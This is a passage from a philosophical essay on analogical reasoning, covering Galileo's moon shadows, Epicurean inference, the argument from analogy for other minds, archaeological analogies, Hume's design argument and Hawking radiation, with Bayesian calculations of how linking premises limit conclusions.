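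According to Norton, Galileo's argument that the moon has mountains depends less on the moon's resemblance to the earth than on the fact that the moving dark patches are shadows, which form where something blocks straight rays of sunlight. Galileo could instead have compared the moon to a person's head turning towards a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of it.

If the patches are shadows, we can use geometry to calculate the height of the moon's peaks. Galileo saw some peaks light up a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the boundary. If the moon's radius is 1,000 miles, that distance is 100 miles. A ray of sunlight that grazes the surface at the boundary and travels another 100 miles to a peak is then √(1000² + 100²) miles from the moon's centre, or about 1,005, so the peak is nearly five miles high, which Galileo rounded down to four.

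The risky step was taking the patches to be shadows. Galileo himself conjectured that a dense vapour might cover the moon, and light grazing the surface would have passed through a lot of it. He had to assume that the vapour did not bend the light enough to make bright points appear where there were no mountains. Another resemblance he saw through the same telescope was misleading, because the moon's large dark areas look like seas but contain no water.

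Norton's account works well for Galileo, who had good reason to think that he was looking at shadows. Bartha objects that in many analogical arguments, the fact that covers both of the things compared is what the arguer hopes to discover, so it cannot justify the argument. For example, some nineteenth-century physicists for many years treated atoms like tuning forks and searched the lines in atomic spectra for the pattern of frequencies that a vibrating body produces. They did not know whether atoms and tuning forks obey the same laws, and quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way.

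### When source and target obey the same equation

Sometimes people know so much about both sides that the inference is almost deductive. An engineer who wants to know where a metal bar will be under most stress when someone twists it can build a model with flowing water. In the theory of twisted bars, the stress at each point of the cross-section depends on a quantity φ that satisfies

∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² = constant

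and has the same value all along the edge. The same equation, with the same condition at the edge, describes an ideal fluid (one without friction) that circulates with equal spin at every point in a tube of the same shape. The steepness of φ gives the stress in the bar and the speed of the fluid in the tube. If the fluid moves twice as fast at one point as at another, then the bar is under twice the stress there.

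The engineer knows that the equations match, whereas Schaumann had to guess that meperidine worked in the same way as morphine. It is still uncertain whether real water and real metal are close enough to the ideal ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of numerous complications in practice. A shared equation also supports conclusions only about the quantities in it. Current in a wire and an ideal fluid in a pipe obey laws of the same form. The voltage difference is the current times a constant, and the pressure difference is the rate of flow times a constant, so doubling the voltage doubles the current just as doubling the pressure doubles the flow. But electricity does not run out of a cut wire the way water runs out of a cut pipe.

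Engineers can also measure how far a match of this sort extends. Osborne Reynolds, a nineteenth-century scientist and engineer, held that hot gas flowing through a tube loses heat to the walls by the same process by which it loses momentum to them. The precise form of his analogy is

f/8 = St,

where f measures the friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the transfer of heat. If f is 0.02, for example, St should be 0.0025. This would be very useful, because friction is fairly easy to measure and heat transfer is not. Norton reports that the equation fails for smooth flow and for liquids in turbulent flow, and holds only roughly for gases in turbulent flow. Engineers found this out by measurement, without any rule for weighing similarities against differences.

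### How the linking premise limits the conclusion

All these arguments need a linking premise, the claim that whatever produces the feature in the source is also at work in the target. For Schaumann it was that meperidine acts on the body in the way that makes morphine relieve pain. Call the linking premise L and the conclusion Q. The law of total probability divides the probability of Q into a part for the case in which L is true and a part for the case in which it is false:

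P(Q) = P(L) × P(Q | L) + (1 − P(L)) × P(Q | not L).

Here P(Q | L) is the probability of the conclusion if the linking premise is true, and it depends on how well we know the source. P(Q | not L) is the probability that the target has the feature for some other reason if the linking premise is false. Suppose P(L) is 0.3, P(Q | L) is 0.95 and P(Q | not L) is 0.1. Then P(Q) is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.355. The table compares two ways of raising P(Q).

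| | Probability of L | Probability of Q if L is true | Probability of Q if L is false | Probability of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.355 |
| With perfect knowledge of the source | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| With better evidence for the link | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.865 |

Better evidence for the link adds 0.51, compared with only 0.015 for perfect knowledge of the source. Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, makes a similar point about a linking premise of the form "if the target has these features, it will have that one too". If this premise is true only nine times out of ten, the argument makes its conclusion only 90% probable, even when all the other premises are certain.

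This also explains why testing more mice helps so little. By the rule of succession, a second thousand unharmed mice would add only 0.0005 to the probability that the next mouse will be unharmed. Someone who thinks it 80 per cent likely that the drug affects people as it affects mice should therefore add only 0.0004 to their probability that it will not harm the first person.

These calculations assume that learning more about the source leaves P(L) unchanged. That is roughly true if we learn only that the feature occurs even more regularly than we thought, but often false if we learn how the feature comes about. For example, if researchers find that an enzyme makes the drug harmless to mice, they can look for that enzyme in people, and the result may bring P(L) close to 1 or 0.

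If P(Q | not L) is high, the conclusion can be probable even when the link is doubtful, but then the analogy adds little support. For example, if most drugs of a certain class are harmless to people, one can expect the next to be harmless without any evidence from mice.

P(L) is hard to estimate. Bartha's requirements help to show whether L is worth taking seriously, and a determination rule makes it certain, but neither gives a figure such as 0.3. Philosophers also disagree about whether an analogy can confirm a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense. Davies proposed a statistic, which he called uniformity, for rules that have exceptions. Suppose you see a green bird of an unfamiliar species, a "shreeble", and want to judge whether the next shreeble will be green. You know ten other species. In nine of them any two birds have the same colour, and in the tenth two birds match only one time in five.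 The average chance of a match is (9 × 1 + 0.2)/10, or 0.92, so the next shreeble is probably green. Davies averages over species instead of individual birds because otherwise one very common species of mixed colours could outweigh the other nine.

This estimate is an induction about links. It is based on comparisons of one bird with another in each of ten species, and it indicates how far we can trust such a comparison in an eleventh. Reid had no such record of comparisons between planets.

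### When several analogies add up

Several analogies often support a conclusion better than one, but how much they add depends on whether they share a linking premise. Suppose two analogies support the conclusion Q, each has its own linking premise with a probability of 0.3, and the premises are independent. The probability that at least one premise is true is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. If Q has a probability of 0.95 when at least one premise is true and 0.1 when neither is, then P(Q) rises from 0.355 with one analogy to about 0.53 with two. But if both analogies depend on the same premise, the second can only raise the probability of Q given that premise, so P(Q) can't exceed 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37.

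| Number of analogies | Probability of Q with separate linking premises | Probability of Q with one shared linking premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.53 | at most 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.81 | at most 0.37 |

Tests of a drug on mice, rats and hamsters mostly rely on the same premise, that people react to the drug as rodents do. A test on dogs relies on a partly different premise. If the drug is harmless to dogs as well as rodents, the first premise may also become more probable, since the drug's harmlessness is then more likely to depend on something all mammals share. This is a reason to choose sources that differ from one another as well as resembling the target.

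Botting discusses a case in which the sources have the feature for different reasons. Suppose one plant is poisonous because of its sap and another because of its seeds. A new plant with similar sap and similar seeds is generally more likely to be poisonous than a plant that resembles only one of them. He notes that there are exceptions, because a trait that the target shares with one source may count against the other connection.

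He also warns against counting one source twice. If people put a second case in a certain class only because it resembles the first, citing it as well adds nothing to the argument. In English law, for example, the House of Lords in 1932 held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in the bottle. The court reasoned that a manufacturer must take reasonable care if the customer has no chance to examine the product. In 1941 a court extended this by analogy to an engineering firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. A lawyer may cite both rulings, and in court the later one has its own authority. But someone who doubts the principle behind the ginger beer ruling should not be much reassured by the lift ruling, because the second court took the principle from the first. The principle did not apply to a workman hurt by a defective crane,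 and a critical difference was that he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

Even when extra analogies do not make a conclusion more probable, they can make it harder to refute. Botting considers four deductive arguments for one conclusion. On a standard view, the conclusion is only as acceptable as the best of the four makes it, but an opponent has to answer all of them. He thinks extra analogies can also strengthen the conclusion, because they can serve as separate pieces of evidence. He admits that this rests on an intuition readers may not share, at least for analogies with invented cases, since an argument should not become stronger just because the arguer has a good imagination.

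### Whether a known link makes the source unnecessary

If the conclusion is only as secure as the link allows, an arguer should want to know the link as well as possible. But fully knowing the link seems to make the source unnecessary. If Aristotle had known that war against neighbours is always an evil, he could have concluded that Athens should not fight Thebes without mentioning the Phocians. Norton more or less accepts this for Galileo, since once we know that the patches on the moon are shadows, the earth is only a convenient illustration. So an analogy seems to be either weak, because the link is doubtful, or superfluous.

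Davies and Russell reply that one can know that a connection holds without knowing what it leads to. Bob may be certain that his car is worth the same as John's without knowing the price, and he cannot work it out from the rule and his own car. In a simpler example from Davies, we might assume that either all the cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge have to pay a toll or none of them do. A driver cannot tell from that assumption whether to have money ready, but can find out whether all the other cars have to pay by watching one go through.

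*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Dialogue*, agrees that a good analogical argument should need its source, and criticises Bartha for being unclear about this. It also remarks that determination rules turn analogy into a purely deductive argument. For Botting, an argument can be deductive and still need its source, so it can also be called an analogy.

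The formula gives the same answer. When P(L) is 1, P(Q) equals P(Q | L), which depends on what we know about the source. If John has sold his car for $3,500, Bob knows roughly what to ask for his own. If John has only guessed at the price, Bob has only a guess too, even if he is certain that the two cars are worth the same.

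## When is analogy the only method available?

Bob could do without John, because a dealer could value his car. People who argue by analogy about claims that cannot be tested directly often say they have no such alternative. The Epicureans said this about atoms, some philosophers have said it about other people's feelings, and some archaeologists have said it about the customs of vanished peoples. They are right only in some cases, and even then it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion.

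### Atoms, figs and the size of the sun

The Epicureans, followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, believed that everything consists of atoms moving through empty space. Nobody could see an atom, so they needed a way to infer what they could not observe from what they could. Philodemus (1941), in *On Methods of Inference*, which scholars usually call *On Signs*, recorded how his teacher Zeno of Sidon and other Epicureans defended their method. He wrote in the first century BC; 1941 is the date of the English translation. Bown (2026), in *When is ‘If the first, the second’ true?*, notes that Philodemus names only one of the Epicureans' opponents, a certain Dionysius. Most scholars think the opponents were Stoics, though one has argued that they were sceptics from Plato's Academy.

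Sedley (2018), in *Epicurean Theories of Knowledge from Hermarchus to Lucretius and Philodemus*, distinguishes two forms of the Epicureans' method of inference from similarity. In one, they inferred that people everywhere are mortal because everyone they had met or read about was mortal. In the other, they inferred that atoms need room to move because visible things do. The first is an induction and the second an analogy, but the Epicureans defended them together, and Philodemus reports the claim that "there is no other correct method of inference besides this".

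The Epicureans' opponents accepted only what scholars call the elimination method. Under this method, something we observe is a reliable sign of an unseen thing if the unseen thing's nonexistence would by itself rule out what we observe. The Epicureans themselves argued that motion is a sign of empty space because nothing could move without empty space. But supposing that people in Libya never die does not by itself rule out that people in Athens are mortal. The opponents concluded that similarity never makes an inference necessary.

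They also complained that similarity is vague. If we may reason from the people we know to people in general, they asked, why not from the living things we know to all living things, or from the bodies we know to all bodies? The last inference would be a problem for Epicureans, because every body anyone has seen has a colour and can perish, but Epicureans held that atoms are colourless, indestructible bodies. The critics also asked whether figs must grow everywhere because they grow here.

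Zeno answered that we should reason from the closest kind available, and only about features that do not vary within it. Plants differ in smell, colour and size even within one region, so we can learn little about what grows elsewhere from the figs we know. But no one who has lost his head has ever grown another, so we can infer that the same holds for people elsewhere. Lifespans vary from country to country, so the Epicureans would infer that the Acrothoites, a people reputed to live long, are mortal, but not that they live only as long as everyone else. Davies similarly checked how far colour varies within ten species of bird before guessing the colour of the next shreeble.

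As for atoms, Zeno pointed out that bodies in the dark have no colour and are still bodies, so being a body is not enough to give a thing colour. He also thought that visible things can perish only because they contain something besides solid body. An atom is solid all through, so on his view it cannot perish. He was claiming what the last section called a critical difference between atoms and visible things.

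The opponents' sharper objection was that similarity was either superfluous or weak. Norton's reading of Galileo raised the same difficulty for analogy. If the Epicureans could show that people are mortal in so far as they are people, they could reach their conclusion by the elimination method alone. If they could not, mortality might be an accident of the people they happened to know. The Epicureans replied that nobody could have learned that people as such are mortal except by meeting many people who differed in every other way and finding no exception. On their view, the elimination method gets its premises from similarity.

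The opponents also said that no one can examine every case, and that examining only some is not enough. The Epicureans thought it was enough to examine many varied cases, add reports from historians and travellers, and find no contrary evidence. Dionysius asked how they could ever establish that there was none. Part of their answer was to accept probability in such matters, as a sailor does when he expects fair winds in summer.

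The Epicureans admitted that reasoning by analogy can go wrong. Someone who lives where an upright pointer casts no shadow at noon on midsummer's day might conclude that it casts none anywhere, and Philodemus blames such a person for not having looked far enough. Travel would correct that mistake, but the Epicureans also used analogy to reason about things nobody could go and observe. Bromius, a fellow student of Philodemus, held that a god must be able to think, that man is the only thinking creature we know, and that nothing therefore prevents a god from having a body like a man's. If he was mistaken, he could not have found out by observing more.

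The last objection was that some things are unique. The magnet is the only kind of stone that draws iron, and a square with sides of 4 is the only square whose perimeter equals its area, so there may also be a race of men somewhere who survive a stab through the heart. The Epicureans replied that the magnet's peculiarity is regular. It would count against them only if, among stones otherwise alike, some drew iron and some did not. They also held that we can infer from the 4 by 4 squares we know to those in other worlds, because no one can conceive of a 4 by 4 square that is different.

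Whether people can conceive of something is a poor test of whether it is possible, because it depends on what they have already encountered. Someone who had never seen a magnet might find a stone that pulls iron inconceivable. For squares, we can use algebra instead. A square with sides of length s has an area of s² and a perimeter of 4s. Since s must be greater than zero, s² = 4s only if s = 4. This is true in every possible world, and we can prove it without comparing one square with another.

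The Epicureans had more trouble with uniqueness when they came to the sun. Epicurus had taught that the sun is about as small as it looks, and Zeno loyally defended him. Dionysius argued that when something on earth takes a long time to reappear from behind an object, it is either moving slowly or very large. The sun reappears slowly after an eclipse, but it moves fast enough to cross the whole sky in twelve hours, so he concluded that it must be very large.

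Zeno made the fair point that Dionysius was himself arguing from similarity. He also answered that the sun is unlike anything on earth. Distant things look hazy and faint, but the sun is brilliant, so perhaps distance does not make it look smaller either, and perhaps it reappears slowly for some reason that applies to nothing else. This second answer hurts Zeno's case more than it helps, because if the sun is that different from earthly things, he can no more infer from them that it is small than Dionysius can infer that it is large.

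In the third century BC Aristarchus of Samos estimated the sun's size without finding anything on earth that resembles it. He reasoned that when the moon is exactly half lit, the lines from the moon to the earth and to the sun meet at a right angle. He put the angle between the moon and the sun, as seen from the earth at that moment, at 87 degrees, which makes the sun 1/cos 87°, or about 19, times as far away as the moon. Since the two look the same size, the sun must also be about 19 times as wide as the moon. The true angle is about 89.85 degrees and the true ratio nearly 400, but even Aristarchus's figure made the sun more than six times as wide as the earth.

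Epicurus too had a method other than analogy. According to Allen's *Epicurean Inferences*, he usually proved a claim about unseen things by showing that its denial has a consequence that observation contradicts. For example, if things could come from nothing, anything could spring up anywhere without a seed, and we can see that this does not happen. This kind of argument does not require the unseen to resemble the seen. Epicurus used analogy mostly to explain things in the sky. Some things on earth shine by their own light and some by borrowed light, so the moon might do either. He accepted every such explanation that observation did not contradict, and Allen thinks he held each of them true somewhere in the infinite universe, or at some time. He did not claim that analogy could show which one is true of our moon.

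Zeno would have said that all these methods ultimately rely on similarity, because only experience of familiar things teaches us that light travels straight or that plants need seeds. Hume and Keynes later made a similar claim about all induction. But if every method relies on similarity, that is no reason to trust any particular comparison. Aristarchus, for example, had to assume that light travels between the sun and the moon as it does on earth, but he did not have to compare the sun with a bonfire.

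### Other people's feelings

It is harder to find an equivalent of Aristarchus's triangle for another person's pain. In an 1865 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Mill asked what reason he had to believe that the figures he saw walking and talking had feelings. His two reasons were that they had bodies like his and that they behaved as he did. He knew from his own case that a body was a condition of having feelings and that feelings caused the behaviour. Suppose Anna burns her hand, feels pain and cries out. When she sees Ben burn his hand and cry out, she infers that he felt pain in between.

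Bertrand Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, turned the linking premise of this argument into a general principle. Suppose that where we can observe both A and B, we have reason to believe that A causes B. Then if we observe A but cannot observe B, B is probable, and if we observe B but cannot observe A, A is probable. He called this a postulate and thought its most important use was to justify the belief in other minds. The second inference is riskier because B may have another cause. When Anna hears a cry, she cannot observe whether the person is in pain, and an actor can cry out without being in pain.

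Mid-twentieth-century philosophers raised three main objections to the argument. One was that Anna can never check its conclusion. We cannot observe the past either, but A. J. Ayer pointed out that Anna could have been born early enough to see the eruption of Vesuvius, whereas she could not have been Ben. Even if she could feel what he feels, the feeling would be hers, which is why Ayer wrote that "telepathy is no better than the telephone".

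Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied in 1972 that the lack of a direct check does not weaken the argument. According to the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, they reasoned that if the conclusion could be confirmed directly, it could also be refuted, so a check could hurt the argument as well as help it. Anna has the same evidence about Ben whether or not she can check her conclusion. This seems right about a single argument, but checks also show how often arguments of a certain kind succeed, and nobody can compile that record for judgments about other people's feelings.

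The objection that has persuaded more people is that Anna generalises from one case. The radio programme Philosophy Talk compares this to seeing two hundred similar cars on a freeway, noticing a box of tissues on the front seat of one, and inferring that all the others have one too. If Anna counts herself as one successful trial, the rule of succession gives a probability of 2/3 that Ben has a mind, and only 2/102 that the next hundred people she meets all do.

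Ayer argued that Anna has far more than one case, because she has felt pain and cried out on hundreds of occasions. But these occasions all come from one person's life, like repeated tests on one copper rod. Hyslop and Jackson objected that these occasions show only that a good deal of human behaviour is accompanied by feelings. That would be true even if half the people in Anna's street felt nothing.

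Hyslop and Jackson argued that one case is enough if it can establish a causal link. A chemist can find a melting point from one sample, and Anna can find out that heat causes her pain by moving her hand towards the stove and away again and noticing that the pain comes and goes. Hyslop saw in 1995 that this leaves a gap, because Anna observes the effect of Ben's supposed pain, and similar effects can have different causes. He therefore proposed to argue from causes to effects.

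1. When Anna burns her hand, a certain state of her brain causes her pain.
2. When Ben burns his hand, his brain is in the same kind of state.
3. Like causes have like effects.
4. Therefore Ben is in pain.

Neuroscientists can investigate the second premise, but the first is a problem because Anna can discover only that pain accompanies this brain state in herself. If pain also requires something peculiar to Anna, Ben may be in the same brain state without feeling pain.

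The chemist could answer this kind of worry by citing earlier work on other compounds, and Anna has a similar answer. Physiologists have compared human bodies in thousands of ways, and organs of the same kind nearly always do the same work. It would be odd if feelings were the one exception. A sceptic will reply that those comparisons concerned things anyone can observe, so they cannot show whether feelings follow the rule. The sceptic is right that no one has tested the rule on feelings in two people, but Anna still has no positive reason to think she is an exception.

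Norman Malcolm raised a more basic objection in 1958. The argument assumes that Anna learns what pain is from her own case and then asks whether Ben has it too, and Malcolm called this the "fundamental error". He was following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared supposing that someone else has just what I have when I am in pain to supposing that it is five o'clock on the sun. The time on earth depends on where the sun stands in the sky, which does not explain what five o'clock would mean on the sun itself. Wittgenstein also argued that if "pain" were Anna's private name for something only she can inspect, she could not tell whether she was using it correctly even of herself, because "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". On this view, Anna has not yet given the claim about Ben any meaning, so it is too early to ask how much evidence she has for it.

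A defender of the argument from analogy can answer that Anna learned the word "pain" from her parents, who used it when she fell over and cried, but that she can still tell her hand hurts without looking in a mirror. The argument depends only on this second fact. Malcolm would reply that if Anna learned the word through behaviour, then behaviour is part of what it means. Ben's cry is then already what Malcolm called a criterion of pain, so Anna does not need to infer anything. Philosophers have found it hard to explain what a criterion is. It has to be weaker than proof, because Ben may be acting, but stronger than a symptom that people have found to accompany pain. Critics doubt that such a connection, if it exists, would justify the certainty we feel about other people.

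Many philosophers now prefer to treat minds the way physicists treat electrons. No one has seen an electron, but physicists believe in electrons because they explain what happens in experiments better than anything else does. This is called inference to the best explanation. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that Ben's having thoughts and feelings explains what he does better than the alternatives, such as that God works him like a puppet or that Anna is the only person whose behaviour has mental causes. This argument does not start from a single case, and it can support the belief that an animal has a mind even if the animal behaves nothing like Anna. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, wrote in 1996 that inference to the best explanation seems as good a solution as we are going to get.

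The argument from explanation is weak on how mental states feel, where the analogy is strong. Andrew Melnyk argued in 1994 that observing behaviour from outside cannot by itself support beliefs about what a mental state is like, such as the way pain hurts. Suppose a scientist who had never felt anything watched Ben pull his hand from the stove. She could infer an inner state that burns cause and that makes people pull away, but she would have no reason to think it felt bad. She might even be able to explain the movement by nerves and muscles alone. Anna knows what such a state feels like because she has been in one. Melnyk can be read as proposing to combine the two arguments, with explanation supporting the belief that Ben has inner states that cause his behaviour, and Anna's own case supporting a belief about how they feel.

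So we can conclude that other people have minds without relying on analogy, but analogy may be the only way to conclude that their pain is like ours. That second conclusion still depends on one case, our own, and on a linking premise that nobody can test in another person.

### Marks on pots and paintings on rock

Archaeologists face a milder version of the problem, because someone could once have watched the potters at work, and the potters may have left other evidence of their habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of clay pots made by the Moche in ancient Peru, some of which have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today make similar marks, which they call *sígnales*, to identify their own pots when they share a kiln or storeroom. By analogy, the Moche marks probably also showed who owned the pots.

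The obvious objection is that more than a thousand years separate the two groups of potters. A mark on a pot could also record its contents, its batch or its intended recipient. The practical use that living potters have for a mark is a natural first guess, but it is little evidence of how many other uses there once were.

The encyclopedia says that analogy may be the only way to learn about the past in such cases, but that archaeologists dispute this. In a 1982 exchange, Richard Gould wanted archaeologists to depend less on resemblances to living peoples, because if they interpret every find by a custom that someone still follows, they will never discover one that has died out. Patty Jo Watson defended analogy as a source of hypotheses that archaeologists can test against what they dig up. "An Analogy by Any Other Name Is Just as Analogical", by the philosopher Alison Wylie, argued that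 Gould's alternative still relied on analogy. She did not think this was a reason for despair, because archaeologists can strengthen an analogy by finding out why living people have the custom and by looking for more evidence of it at the ancient site.

The Moche marks show how this might work. Living potters suggested what to look for, as the sparks in Franklin's laboratory did for lightning. If the marks identified owners, pots from a single firing should often carry several different marks, and pots with the same mark should tend to share small habits of manufacture, such as the way the potter finished the rim. If the marks instead recorded contents, they should vary with the pot's shape or the residues inside it. None of these expectations is certain, since one potter might have worked for two owners. But an excavator who finds a kiln can check them without knowing anything about potters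 in modern Peru.

The rock art of the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, allows archaeologists to combine more kinds of evidence. Paintings in the Drakensberg mountains show dying eland (a large antelope) with lowered heads and crossed legs. A human figure standing beside one of them has its legs crossed in the same way. The archaeologist David Lewis-Williams interpreted many such scenes as pictures of healers in trance. In the twentieth century, San healers in the Kalahari desert still danced themselves into a trance, which they described as a kind of death. The analogy spans a great distance, and the people of the Kalahari did not paint on rocks. But in the 1870s, San men from farther south had told European scholars that their healers bled from the nose, as some of the painted figures do.

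Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, defends a moderate use of such analogies, in which the living society gives limited support and must be combined with other evidence. The nosebleeds are valuable evidence of trance because a painter with another subject in mind would have had little reason to include them. They do not show that every painting concerns trance, and critics of Lewis-Williams think he stretched the interpretation too far. Using either the statements from the 1870s or the Kalahari dances as evidence also requires assuming that the painters held beliefs like those of other San, so the two together add less than independent evidence would. The painted details help test that assumption, but another living example of the same dance would not.

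### A designer of the universe

Archaeologists can usually dig another site, but David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, applies analogy to the world as a whole, which has no second example. One speaker, Cleanthes, compares the world to a great machine made up of smaller machines, whose parts fit one another and serve purposes. Machines built by people have the same kind of order, and they come from minds. He argues that like effects have like causes, so the world probably comes from something like a human mind, though a much greater one.

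This relies on the principle that Hyslop thought unsafe when Anna reasoned from Ben's cry to his pain. Philo, the sceptic of the *Dialogues*, attacks it by arranging inferences in order of strength. When we see a house, we are sure that it had a builder, because we have seen builders make houses. Once we know that blood circulates in a few people, we have no doubt that it circulates in everyone. If we knew only that it circulates in frogs and fish, we could still presume with some confidence that it does so in people. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is much weaker, and Philo adds that those who drew it turned out to be wrong. The universe resembles a house far less than a plant resembles a frog, so he allows Cleanthes no more than a guess.

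Philo's main objection is that the universe is unique. We connect houses with builders because we have observed the two together many times, but nobody has watched even one universe being made. Cleanthes answers that one could raise the same objection to Copernicus's claim that the earth moves, since nobody has seen other earths moving. Philo replies that we have, because the moon and the planets are other earths, and astronomers can watch them turn.

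In his reply, Philo concedes that uniqueness alone does not block an inference, since the earth is unique under one description and one planet among several under another. Cleanthes uses this point when he imagines a voice from the clouds speaking to every nation at the same moment, each in its own language. No one has ever heard such a voice, but everyone who heard it would infer that a mind was behind it. He is surely right, because nothing else we know of produces sentences that match the listener's language.

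Unlike speech, order has several known causes. Philo points out that a tree gives order to its seedling without knowing anything about order, and that an animal does the same for its young. He names reason, instinct, animal reproduction and plant growth as four sources of order that we can observe in our own corner of the world. The world looks to him at least as much like an animal or a plant as like a loom, so perhaps it grew from a seed. If the four comparisons are equally good and only one of them can be right, none of their linking premises can have a probability above 1/4. Even if we grant Cleanthes the comparison with a builder, it also supports conclusions he doesn't want. Many people work together on a house, so perhaps several gods made the world. Shipwrights improve on earlier ships, so perhaps there were botched worlds before this one.

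Cleanthes could give up the comparison and argue instead that a designer is the best explanation of the order we see. He would then have to deal with rival explanations, such as one that Philo takes from Epicurus. If a finite amount of matter moves about forever, it will eventually fall into an arrangement that sustains itself, and anything in a lasting arrangement will appear to have parts that suit one another. This is only a sketch, and Philo admits that it has difficulties. Eighty years later, Darwin had a much better explanation for living things, which biologists could test.

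An explanation of something unique can also have consequences that we can observe. In 1948 the physicists Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that if the universe began in a hot, dense state, faint radiation from that time should still fill space, at a temperature of about 5 degrees above absolute zero. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported such radiation, at about 3 degrees. We still have only one universe to observe, and nobody has compared its beginning with another's. Physicists had to assume that matter and radiation behaved then as they do in laboratories, but they had many independent reasons to believe this.

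Nobody can make a similar calculation from Cleanthes's designer until Cleanthes says what the designer wanted. When he says the designer is benevolent, Philo asks why there is so much pain. Cleanthes can answer that the pain serves some unknown purpose, and that may be so, but each such answer leaves fewer observations that could count for or against his claim. By the end, Philo is willing to grant that whatever causes the order in the universe probably bears some remote analogy to human intelligence. This concedes little, because nobody can work out from so remote a resemblance how to live or what to expect.

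### What the lack of an alternative changes

People who call analogy the only method usually mean that they have only one familiar thing to compare with the target. That was also true of the sun, yet Aristarchus could reason about it by other means. Before accepting that nothing else bears on a claim, we should ask what the claim would explain and what else we could expect to observe if it were true, including any traces the supposed events would have left.

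Sometimes analogy is the only method available. In the earlier example, a linking premise with a probability of 0.3 gave a conclusion a probability of 0.355. Another kind of evidence may raise or lower that figure, but finding out only that no other evidence is available leaves it at 0.355, because the number of other methods is not part of the calculation. The exception is when the missing evidence should have turned up. For example, if an archaeologist finds a full kiln in which every pot has the same mark, that is some evidence against the theory that potters marked their own pots.

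Analogy does not become more reliable when it is the only method available, even though we often have to act on the best evidence we have. Suppose the only witness to a robbery saw the thief at dusk from two hundred metres away. The police will follow up his description because they have no other, but the lack of other witnesses did not help him see any better. A jury that hears only his evidence can decide that it does not know who the thief was, and does not have to choose the most likely suspect.

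## Can an experiment on a stand-in replace a direct test?

The police cannot rerun the robbery, but they could put an officer where the thief stood, at dusk, and ask the witness to describe the officer from two hundred metres away. The officer would be a stand-in, something people study in place of a target they cannot study. The police would learn something new about how much the witness could have seen. Most analogies, like rereading the witness's statement, only rearrange what people already know.

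### Raising a probability without new evidence

Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them when new evidence comes in. If K stands for everything someone already knows, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H for that person when

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K).

Analogical arguments do not fit this definition well. When Franklin wrote his note in 1749, he already knew the twelve features that lightning shares with the electrical fluid. They were part of K, so adding them again does not change the probability that points attract lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two further problems. An analogical argument may be impossible to sum up in a single statement E, and a new hypothesis may not yet have a probability for the evidence to raise.

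In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. His argument counts against the idea that Franklin should have become more confident just from seeing the resemblances together. In a simplified version, Peter puts the probability of life on a certain planet at 0.3. His rule is to add 0.2 whenever he has listed a planet's resemblances to the earth, and he intends to make such a list tonight from facts he already knows. A ticket pays a dollar if the planet has life. Today Peter thinks 30 cents is a fair price and sells a ticket to a bookmaker. Tomorrow he will think 50 cents is fair and buy it back. He loses 20 cents whether or not the planet has life, and a bookmaker who knows his rule can see this in advance.

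Wesley Salmon suggested avoiding the problem by using analogy to help set the starting probability of a new hypothesis. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is a hundred times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A hypothesis that started at 0.1 then rises to about 0.92, but one that started at one in a million rises only to about one in ten thousand. An analogy that persuades people to start at 0.1 therefore allows the experiment to make the hypothesis probable, although the analogy is not itself evidence in the Bayesian sense.

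Salmon's suggestion covers only new hypotheses. Archaeologists often change their minds about old ones after reinterpreting old finds in light of a comparison. Some Bayesians allow this, as long as people follow no fixed rule when they revise their starting probabilities. If Peter has no rule, the bookmaker cannot predict which way he will revise and so cannot plan the two trades. This protects Peter's money but does not show that 0.5 is a better figure than 0.3, and the encyclopedia concedes that it leaves a "dark corner" where people revise probabilities without clear rules.

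Neither reply helps much when nobody can test the claim. Salmon didn't worry much about starting probabilities because later observations tend to correct a bad one. Without later observations, the starting probability is also the final one. New evidence would be better, and some physicists think they can get evidence about black holes from laboratory experiments.

### Hawking radiation and Unruh's waterfall

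A black hole has a boundary, called the horizon, and not even light can escape from inside it. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should nevertheless glow faintly, as a warm body does. In the usual rough picture, pairs of particles constantly appear in empty space and normally recombine at once. If a pair appears next to the horizon, one particle may fall in while the other escapes, and the escaping particles make up the glow.

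Larger black holes glow more faintly. One with the mass of the sun would have a temperature of about 0.00000006 degrees above absolute zero, and the radiation left over from the early universe, at about 3 degrees, would drown out its glow. Very small black holes would be hotter, but astronomers have not found any. *On the nature of the black hole information problem* (2025) concludes that confirmation by experiment may not be possible for the foreseeable future.

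Most physicists believe in the radiation anyway, partly because they have derived it in several different ways. But Hawking's calculation has a known weakness. Light that escapes from near the horizon is stretched enormously on the way out, so tracing the radiation back to its origin leads to wavelengths so short that no tested theory applies to them. Hawking also used quantum theory for matter but Einstein's non-quantum theory for gravity. *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* (2025) raises the worry that the radiation is "just an artifact of an approximation pushed far beyond its limits".

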